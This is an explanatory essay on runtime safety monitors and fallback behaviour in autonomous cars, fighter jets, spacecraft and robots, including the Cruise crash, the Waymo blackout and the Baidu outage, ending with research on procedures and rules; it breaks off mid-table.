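A monitor also has to switch slightly before the car reaches the boundary of *R*, because it checks the car's state only once per cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method, which shrinks the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the car could be 1.5 metres closer and slightly faster by the next check. With a loop delay of half a second, the monitor should switch when the obstacle is about 28.4 metres away instead of 26.3.

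The table also shows that prevention and recovery can support each other. A car that slows to 10 m/s near a school can stop in just over 18 metres, even with a slow detector. On a slippery road, a monitor that still uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² would overestimate the recoverable set by almost 19 metres.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail to respond to an imminent violation (a *missed detection*) or start the fallback when no violation is imminent (a *false alarm*). Statisticians write *β* for the probability of a missed detection and *α* for the probability of a false alarm. For a given detector, a more sensitive threshold generally lowers *β* and raises *α*.

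The right balance between missed failures and false alarms depends on how much harm each would do. If a lift fails to detect a person between its closing doors, that person could be injured, while reopening the doors unnecessarily delays passengers by a few seconds. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, make a similar comparison for commercial autonomous vehicles, where a needless stop is probably less serious than hitting a pedestrian. That favours a sensitive detector, although a sudden stop in fast traffic can also be dangerous.

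Even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms because a monitor makes so many checks. A monitor that checks a car's systems ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the car stops needlessly about once every three hours. If genuine emergencies occur once in 1,000 hours, the monitor produces about 360 false alarms for each genuine emergency.

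Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms are extremely rare. But waiting for two further checks takes 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 3 metres, and a detector that recognises a pedestrian in 90% of images recognises the pedestrian in all three only about 73% of the time. The errors may also not be independent. Low sun, for example, can whiten every image for several seconds, causing the same false alarm or miss in each. A second type of sensor therefore usually helps more than another image from the same camera.

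### A recovery system for fighter pilots

One of the best-documented automatic recovery systems in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to respond, for example after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to an official account, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

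Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was not enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. It resembles a Simplex system in which the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller.

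The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, a climb in which the pilot feels five times their normal weight. The system takes control when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

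This rule depends on an accurate model of the escape manoeuvre, because an aircraft pulling up follows a different path from one that keeps diving. Developers build the model from simulations or test flights, and the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* says that verifying the model is critical to verifying the whole system.

#### How late is late enough?

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so starting the recovery too early could interfere with their mission. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

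To decide when an intervention becomes a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the *time available*, which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less time than that remaining, an aware pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. This leaves a very short window, in which an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 150 metres.

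False alarms can also cause missed detections, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off, leaving them unprotected. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked the familiar recovery manoeuvre and a display in which two arrows move together as an automatic recovery approaches. The study was small and its participants knew the system well, so its findings may not apply to every squadron. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

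*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists three "do no harm" requirements for the recovery manoeuvre: it must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, it must not lead to uncontrollable flight, and the pilot must be able to intervene. The collision avoidance system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so its software checks that components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible.

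The pilot's right to intervene was controversial. The test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time, but changed its view after these tests. Mark Skoog, one of the testers, explains in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* that even a slight override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. Hobbs and colleagues' conceptual requirements nevertheless allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery.

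#### What has it achieved?

Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers flew an F-16 for 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover, and at the third call Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

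The official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), which gives no newer count.

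Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The system activated in three incidents involving F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considers one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022). A count of saves also excludes crashes that the system failed to prevent. The often-quoted 98% is a design target for the share of past accidents the system could have prevented, not a success rate measured in service. Still, the 2016 recovery is hard to dispute as a save because the pilot was unconscious.

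Auto GCAS has an easier task than a robotaxi in two respects. Mountains do not move, so a stored map can show where the danger is, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case. A car has to detect people and vehicles that are not on any map, and braking is not always the best response.

### Robots that learn to recover

For many robots, nobody can write down the right recovery in advance. A robot arm that drops a cup may need to reach under a table, move a plate or ask for help. Researchers have therefore tried to build robots that learn how to recover.

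In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, producing a *policy* that selects an action for each situation. Because trial and error can damage a real robot, researchers sometimes use a runtime assurance mechanism, or *shield*, to block dangerous actions during training. Around 2020, some researchers trained the fallback as well. One policy learned the task, and a separate *recovery policy* learned to move the robot away from danger. Another network estimated the risk of each proposed action, and the recovery policy took over when the estimate exceeded a threshold. This resembles Simplex, except that all three parts are learned.

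Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produce movements. Many of these robots' failures break no limit on speed or force, so a conventional monitor does not detect them. For example, the arm may close its gripper beside the cup or put the wrong cup on the shelf.

A learned monitor can look for failures in several ways. Developers can record successful and failed attempts and train a small network to predict failure from the main model's internal activations. They can also give the camera images to a separate vision-language model, which judges whether a step has succeeded and suggests a correction. The robot might then open its gripper, move back and try again.

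A detector's accuracy alone does not show how much such a system helps. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts without a monitor. A monitor detects 24 of the 30 failures in time, and recovery then succeeds in half of those cases, which raises the total to 82. But the monitor also interrupts 8 attempts that would have succeeded, and 4 of those now fail, so the final total is 78. A fair test would also include an arm that gets a second attempt after a failure without any diagnosis, because some of the benefit credited to diagnosis may come from the extra time.

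### When the monitor itself is learned

A learned monitor can detect failures that no simple rule describes, but it weakens the argument for trusting a Simplex system. That argument relies on a verified description of the states from which the system can recover. Engineers can derive this description from the laws of motion for a car in front of a wall. But when a robot arm is holding a full cup among other dishes, a network has to estimate from images whether it can still recover, and no proof guarantees that the estimate is right.

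The evidence about the monitor is then statistical. If it detects all 300 failures in a test, the rule of three lets testers claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of failures. The claim applies to failures like those in the test. A robot most needs a monitor when it encounters an unfamiliar object or a new kitchen, where the failures may be different.

Developers can replace the complex controller without changing a conventional monitor. But if the monitor reads the controller's internal activations, they have to retest it after each update and may have to retrain it, because retraining the controller may change what those activations mean.

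The controller and the monitor may also fail together. If developers train both on the same pictures, neither may recognise a transparent cup. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that independently developed components make a system more reliable, but warn that it is very difficult to calculate by how much. Engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because the errors may not be independent. When each component fails in 1% of cases, both fail together in 0.01% of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 1% if they tend to fail on the same cases. Attackers may also target the monitor. Bagchi and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers altered unfamiliar inputs so that the detectors meant to flag them did not.

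Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting strongly verified *guards* around learned components. A guard enforces limits on a few quantities that engineers can measure from outside, much as a nuclear plant's protection system monitors pressure, temperature and flow without a detailed picture of the core. For the robot arm, a guard could limit speed, force and the area in which the arm may move. This can stop the arm from striking a person hard, but it would not detect that the arm had picked up the wrong medicine.

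A robot can use both kinds of monitor if the learned one can request a stop or a retry but cannot raise the speed limit or switch off the guard. The guard's limits still apply if the learned monitor misses a failure, and a false alarm only delays the arm, provided that stopping is safe in its current position.

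## What state should a machine fall back to, and when does the fallback do harm?

Stopping is the most common fallback because it suits so many problems. A robot arm that stops over an empty table is safe, and so is a delivery robot that stops on the pavement. But a car that stops in a freeway lane at night may be in more danger than it was while moving. Designers therefore have to decide where a fallback should end as well as when it should start, and the right answer depends on the machine's surroundings.

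### The minimal risk condition

An automated car's fallback aims for a stopped state that engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

A car can meet J3016's definition of a "minimal risk condition" even when a less risky option is available. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the standard requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that it disclaims any safety scope.

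Suppose a robotaxi loses one of its cameras on an unlit freeway, where traffic moves at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi stops in its lane, that driver travels 45 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so they must notice the robotaxi from 120 metres away. If the robotaxi continues at 15 m/s, the driver only has to slow to that speed and can notice it from about 41 metres away. The robotaxi's remaining sensors may be good enough to reach the next exit at 15 m/s. Continuing may well be safer than stopping in the lane, even though only stopping puts the robotaxi in a minimal risk condition.

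The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the stopped state it calls a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he applies the idea to a robotaxi that pauses in an active lane, as no human driver would, while it waits for remote advice. He thinks such a car arguably belongs at level 3, because it has not reached an acceptable state without a person's help. He also reports, with regret, that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would be more modest, but J3016 would still lack the minimum standard he wants.

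### A car, an aircraft and a spacecraft

A car can usually stop within seconds and stay where it is for hours. The difficulty is finding a place to stop where it endangers nobody.

An aeroplane can stop safely only at the beginning of its flight. Before each take-off, an airliner's crew calculates a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, they brake. Above it, too little runway remains to stop, so they take off with the failed engine and come back to land. If an engine fails later in the flight, the fallback is to keep flying to a suitable runway, and airlines plan the routes of twin-engine aircraft so that one is always within reach on a single engine. This fallback uses up reserves of fuel, height and thrust. A small drone that loses its radio link can hover only until its battery runs down, so designers often program it to fly home or land.

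A spacecraft far from Earth can often wait safely for instructions. When its software detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters *safe mode*. It halts its observations, switches off equipment it does not need to survive, turns any solar panels towards the Sun, and points an antenna at Earth. Engineers then study the data and send instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but engineers had the probe ready to resume its observations within three days.

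If the same wait had come ten days later, the mission would have lost most of its pictures of Pluto. Waiting is also the wrong fallback while a probe is firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet, because the probe may fly past if the engine shuts down. Engineers therefore usually program the spacecraft to continue the burn through faults that would otherwise trigger safe mode.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What the fallback needs | When it can do harm |
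|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop, preferably off the road | A clear place and an accurate view of the surroundings | In a live lane, or with a person under the car |
| Aeroplane | Fly to a runway and land | Thrust or height, fuel and a runway within reach | When the damage makes a long diversion more dangerous than an immediate landing |
| Spacecraft | Safe mode | Power, a radio link and time | During an orbital burn or a brief encounter |

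A robotaxi that stops and asks a person for advice is doing something similar to a spacecraft in safe mode. But unlike the spacecraft, which waits in empty space, the robotaxi may block an ambulance while it waits.

### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a car can cause harm on its way to a minimal risk condition. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and had no passengers, safety driver or continuous remote supervision. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from technical investigators. Parts of the technical report are redacted, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

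At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived.

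She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between two other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she fell into the path of the Cruise car.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
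| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would avoid her |
| −0.25 s | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
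| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. If it had not responded to wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The emergency stop had needed very little information. The software had largely lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. Braking came late, but it was the right response to any object. Pulling over, however, required the software to identify the type of collision correctly, because the maneuver clears the lane for other traffic after a light knock on the side but can drag a person along the road if the car has run them over.

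Several weaknesses contributed to the wrong diagnosis. The car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar at impact, and a mapping error helped start the second movement. But a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. They also wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

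The car restarted about 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene. Remote staff connected about three seconds later. One account describes the pedestrian on the bonnet, audible bumps, and a car that was "already pulling over to the side". If the car had waited even ten seconds, the staff might have kept it stopped.

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. He also argues that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. Few cars can detect what is underneath them, so this rule would often keep a car in place until a person had checked. The delay seems worth accepting, because waiting unnecessarily after a harmless collision blocks a lane for a few minutes, whereas moving unnecessarily after a serious one can cripple or kill someone.

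The wheel-slip check limited the harm although the software never detected that a person was trapped. It relied on a quantity the car could measure directly, much like the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around learned components. But the check took effect only four seconds after the car restarted, and the car took another three seconds to stop. A ban on moving for a fixed time after any detected collision would also have worked without a correct diagnosis, and would have applied before the dragging began.

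Koopman suggests that public criticism may have influenced Cruise to design its car to restart so quickly. In August 2023 a long line of stopped Cruise cars had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the city had complained about interference with emergency crews. He cites no internal document confirming that this was the motive.

Cruise's staff also misunderstood the crash at first. About 20 minutes after it happened, the company classified it as a minor collision, although the remote contractors had seen and heard it. Nobody at Cruise or its contractors appears to have called the emergency services, but a bystander did. The crisis team did not establish until 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise then failed to volunteer this to several regulators, and on 24 October California suspended its permits. The company recalled 950 vehicles and later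 closed its robotaxi business.

### Asking a person for help

Waiting for advice helps only if somebody answers soon. In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers a machine's questions or suggests a course, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond to requests from the cars but do not monitor them continuously. The driving software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They worked at four centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car.

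Whether that is enough staff depends on how often the cars request help, which the industry keeps secret. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven declined to answer, according to its *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies that gave average one-way signal delays reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such delays matter when a person is driving the car remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph. They matter much less when a stationary car needs advice about a junction, because the main delay is then the wait for a free agent.

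Several companies told the inquiry that a car enters a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, if it cannot reach an assistant in time. The senator's staff object that this assumes the car can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for, which may not be possible in a blocked junction.

An assistant can also give the wrong answer. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey is a persistent critic of the industry, and one incident does not show how often software accepts bad advice, but it does refute the claim that the software always rejects it. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the relevant question is whether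 the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes to request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first full account, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

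In a later filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

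Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, an average of about two stops for each car in the area. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

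City records show the effect on other people. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city received reports of 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them affected the fire department:

- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews.
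- A stationary Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Another car fully blocked a street near a working fire and held up a fire crew. A dispatcher who had called Waymo for help was still on hold at least eight minutes later.

Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which ended new trips but did not clear the cars already in the streets.

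SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. Its staff did not keep their records for this purpose, and they probably missed many incidents because they had more urgent work. Still, the ambulance's delay alone shows that a fallback can do harm even when thousands of crossings succeed. The harm depended on a small number of cars that stopped in the wrong places for a long time.

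### How a short surge becomes a long wait

A company can have enough remote operators for an ordinary day and far too few for a blackout. Suppose that 2,000 cars share 30 operators and that each request takes 30 seconds to handle, so the operators can clear 60 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 50 minutes on average, which makes 40 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, more than 60 requests arrive in only about one minute in a thousand, and the operators soon catch up.

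Now the traffic lights fail, and 100 requests arrive every minute. If *λ* is the number of requests that arrive per minute and *μ* is the number that the operators clear, the backlog after *t* minutes is

(*λ* − *μ*)*t*

and a new request has to wait (*λ* − *μ*)*t*/*μ* minutes. After three minutes, 120 cars are waiting and the delay is two minutes. After ten minutes, the backlog is (100 − 60) × 10 = 400 cars. The next car to ask waits 400/60 minutes, or nearly seven minutes, for an answer that takes 30 seconds.

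The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests return to 40 a minute, the operators reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it. This calculation leaves out two opposing effects. Waiting cars make no new requests, but they block other cars, which may then need help too.

The company in the example could avoid a growing backlog by employing 50 operators, but 30 of them would have nothing to do on an average day. It could also respond earlier: if it notices the surge after two minutes and brings requests back to 40 a minute, the backlog reaches only 80 cars and disappears in four minutes. Finally, it could answer the most urgent requests first, so that a car blocking an ambulance would no longer wait behind hundreds of cars that are blocking nobody, although the queue would be just as long.

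Requests for help from a large fleet are predictable as long as the cars run into difficulties independently. A blackout gives all the cars the same difficulty at once, so a staffing plan based on averages fails. This is a *common cause* failure, like low sun blinding two cameras that face the same direction.

### Competing explanations and later fixes

Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. Lost connections may also have contributed, because an agent cannot answer a car with no signal. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes cars that lost contact with their base. The public evidence does not show how much each problem contributed.

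Smith adds that the remote agents may have had no suggestions that the cars' software would accept, or that the company may have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

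Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The timing partly supports him, because signals had been failing since noon and Waymo continued its service for almost an hour after requests surged. But the confirmation checks were part of the cars' design, and Waymo had kept a rule from its early deployment after the fleet had grown much larger. The failure therefore came from the combination of software and operations.

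Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks less human involvement would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, and blamed rules that require one.

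Riggs is probably right that a car should be able to leave a junction without a network connection, especially in a city that expects earthquakes. But a car that can move without permission can also repeat Cruise's mistake. A car that has just hit something should therefore stay still until somebody has checked that it is safe to move, while a car that is only unsure about a traffic light that is out should clear the junction if it can see a safe way through.

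Waymo's own changes mostly reduce the number of requests. By the end of January 2026, it had a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. It also had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March, its representatives apologised for the communication failures and described better training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. KQED reported that they gave no figure for the extra staff and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software.

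Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but cars then cross more dark junctions without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are only limited evidence that this is safe, because the cars presumably requested confirmation at the junctions where their software was least certain, and they now have to cross those junctions with less help.

Stationary robotaxis were a problem in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when Waymo cars were part of a severe traffic jam. The mayor then asked the state for new standards for autonomous vehicles at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The jam does not show that the December fixes failed, because crowds and road closures differ from a power cut, but it does show that preparing for one common cause of failure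 leaves a fleet exposed to others.

### When a whole fleet stops

The largest comparable stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March. According to Caixin Global (2026), police began to receive reports at 8:57 pm and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure. They reported no injuries.

Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one passenger whose screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told help was on its way, and eventually opened the door and left. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune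 that others remained in their cars for up to two hours. Online videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

Baidu had no immediate comment, and neither it nor the police gave a detailed technical cause in these accounts. A faulty update, a failed server and a lost network connection are all possible. The cars on the ring road were stationary and therefore stable, but few people would call a middle lane at night a place of minimal risk, and Smith's proposed floor would exclude it.

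Waymo's cars in San Francisco could still drive, and most of the stopped ones moved on after a delay, but Baidu's cars in Wuhan showed a driving system malfunction and had to wait for staff. Recovery crews, like remote operators, are sized for how often cars fail separately. A company with enough roadside workers for two or three breakdowns an evening cannot reach 100 cars quickly, especially if those cars are blocking the roads the workers need.

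Regulators also tend to act against the whole fleet, or even the whole industry. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, including those of Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In November 2026, a state order stopped Waymo from driving on California's freeways after trouble with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

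A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds of cars use it together. If twenty robotaxis pull over beside a fire station, they can block the street, while one would only be a nuisance. Designers can reduce this risk by equipping each car to leave a live lane on its own when its connection fails, and by sending software updates to a few cars before the rest. An operator can also limit how many cars enter an area where signals are failing, and direct those already inside to different streets. These measures need somebody to monitor the whole fleet, because a car cannot detect from its own sensors that 800 others are about to stop.

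## How can a procedure fit the situation and be checked just before the action?

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the Cruise car moved without establishing that. Waymo's rule that cars request confirmation at junctions with dark traffic lights worked only while few cars needed an answer at once.

Both companies had written instructions that depended on conditions that did not hold when the cars acted. Designers can try to write instructions that fit more situations, and they can make the machine check the conditions immediately before each step. Research on how people use written procedures is relevant to both approaches.

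### Why fixed procedures fail

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) gives several reasons to doubt the common view that the written procedure is the safest way to do a job and that accidents happen when people depart from it. Departures from procedure are about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding one in an accident investigation does not show that it was the cause. Some procedures also leave no way to finish the work. For example, an aircraft mechanic may have half an hour before the next flight, with the aeroplane parked far from base and the right spare part unavailable. Employees in a labour dispute can stop a job from getting done just by following every instruction, a tactic known as "work to rule".

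Following a procedure can be fatal. Dekker writes that the firefighters who died in the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire were the ones who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

Dekker describes a "double bind" in which people may fail to adapt a procedure that no longer fits, or may adapt it in a way that makes matters worse. His main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998 after its pilots smelled smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, and worked through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the pilots lost control and all 229 people on board died. Canadian investigators concluded in 2003 that the fire had spread too fast for the crew to land safely at Halifax even with an immediate descent, which weakens the example. But the pilots could not have known that, so they still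 faced the dilemma Dekker describes.

Pressing people harder to comply does not remove the double bind. Dekker argues that people then want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to collect it.

### Two models of rules

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing models. In model 1, experts and managers fix the rules in advance as limits on what workers may do, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In model 2, rules are local and changeable, and a competent worker is one who can adapt them to the variety of real situations. (Dekker had used the same numbers for a similar pair ten years earlier.)

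Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, list several practical advantages of model 1: inspectors can check written rules, and novices can follow them before developing their own judgement. Under model 2, experienced staff can finish jobs that the rule-writers did not foresee, but they may leave no clear procedure for training others.

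The same researchers examined how the models work in a Dutch air force squadron with 55 employees and about 30 aircraft. They interviewed 12 people and collected 33 situations in which following the rules conflicted with another goal, such as safety, productivity or building expertise. In 30 of them, the official way of working complied with the rules but did not achieve the other goals. Staff had found workarounds in 22 of the 33, and 20 of these workarounds achieved the goals. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff condensed the necessary information onto a single page.

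Twelve of the 22 workarounds broke a rule or guideline. The researchers judged that three of those slightly increased the safety risk and two reduced it. More worryingly, the squadron had tested only one of the 22 for new risks. Because managers expected full compliance, staff had reason to keep many of their solutions within the unit, where nobody else could examine or copy them. The study is small, and the researchers chose this squadron because they expected it to be good at workarounds, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

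French safety specialists similarly distinguish rule-based safety (*sécurité réglée*) from managed safety (*sécurité gérée*). In the foreword to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), Eric Marsden explains that rule-based safety relies on careful design and compliance with procedures, while managed safety relies on frontline experts who can handle the unexpected. In *Professionals, experts, and super experts*, Amalberti says managed safety covers intelligent action where no procedure exists. It can begin with something as small as an operator extending a procedure to a case its writers left out, as Besnard describes in *Our thoughts on safety culture* (2016).

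The French terms describe where safety comes from, while Hale and Borys's models describe what people think rules are for. A company can therefore depend heavily on managed safety while its managers believe in model 1, as the Dutch squadron did. In *Articulation between compliance and initiative in safety management*, Marsden, Perinet and Pariès treat the two kinds of safety as complementary and reject the idea that one can grow only at the other's expense. However, Amalberti points out that experts, whom colleagues admire as life-savers, also take more risks and have more accidents than the average person.

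### Matching the rule to the uncertainty

Gudela Grote, in a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book, proposes choosing the type of rule according to how uncertain the right action is. Applied to an offshore gas platform, her scheme might look like this:

| Uncertainty about the right action | Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
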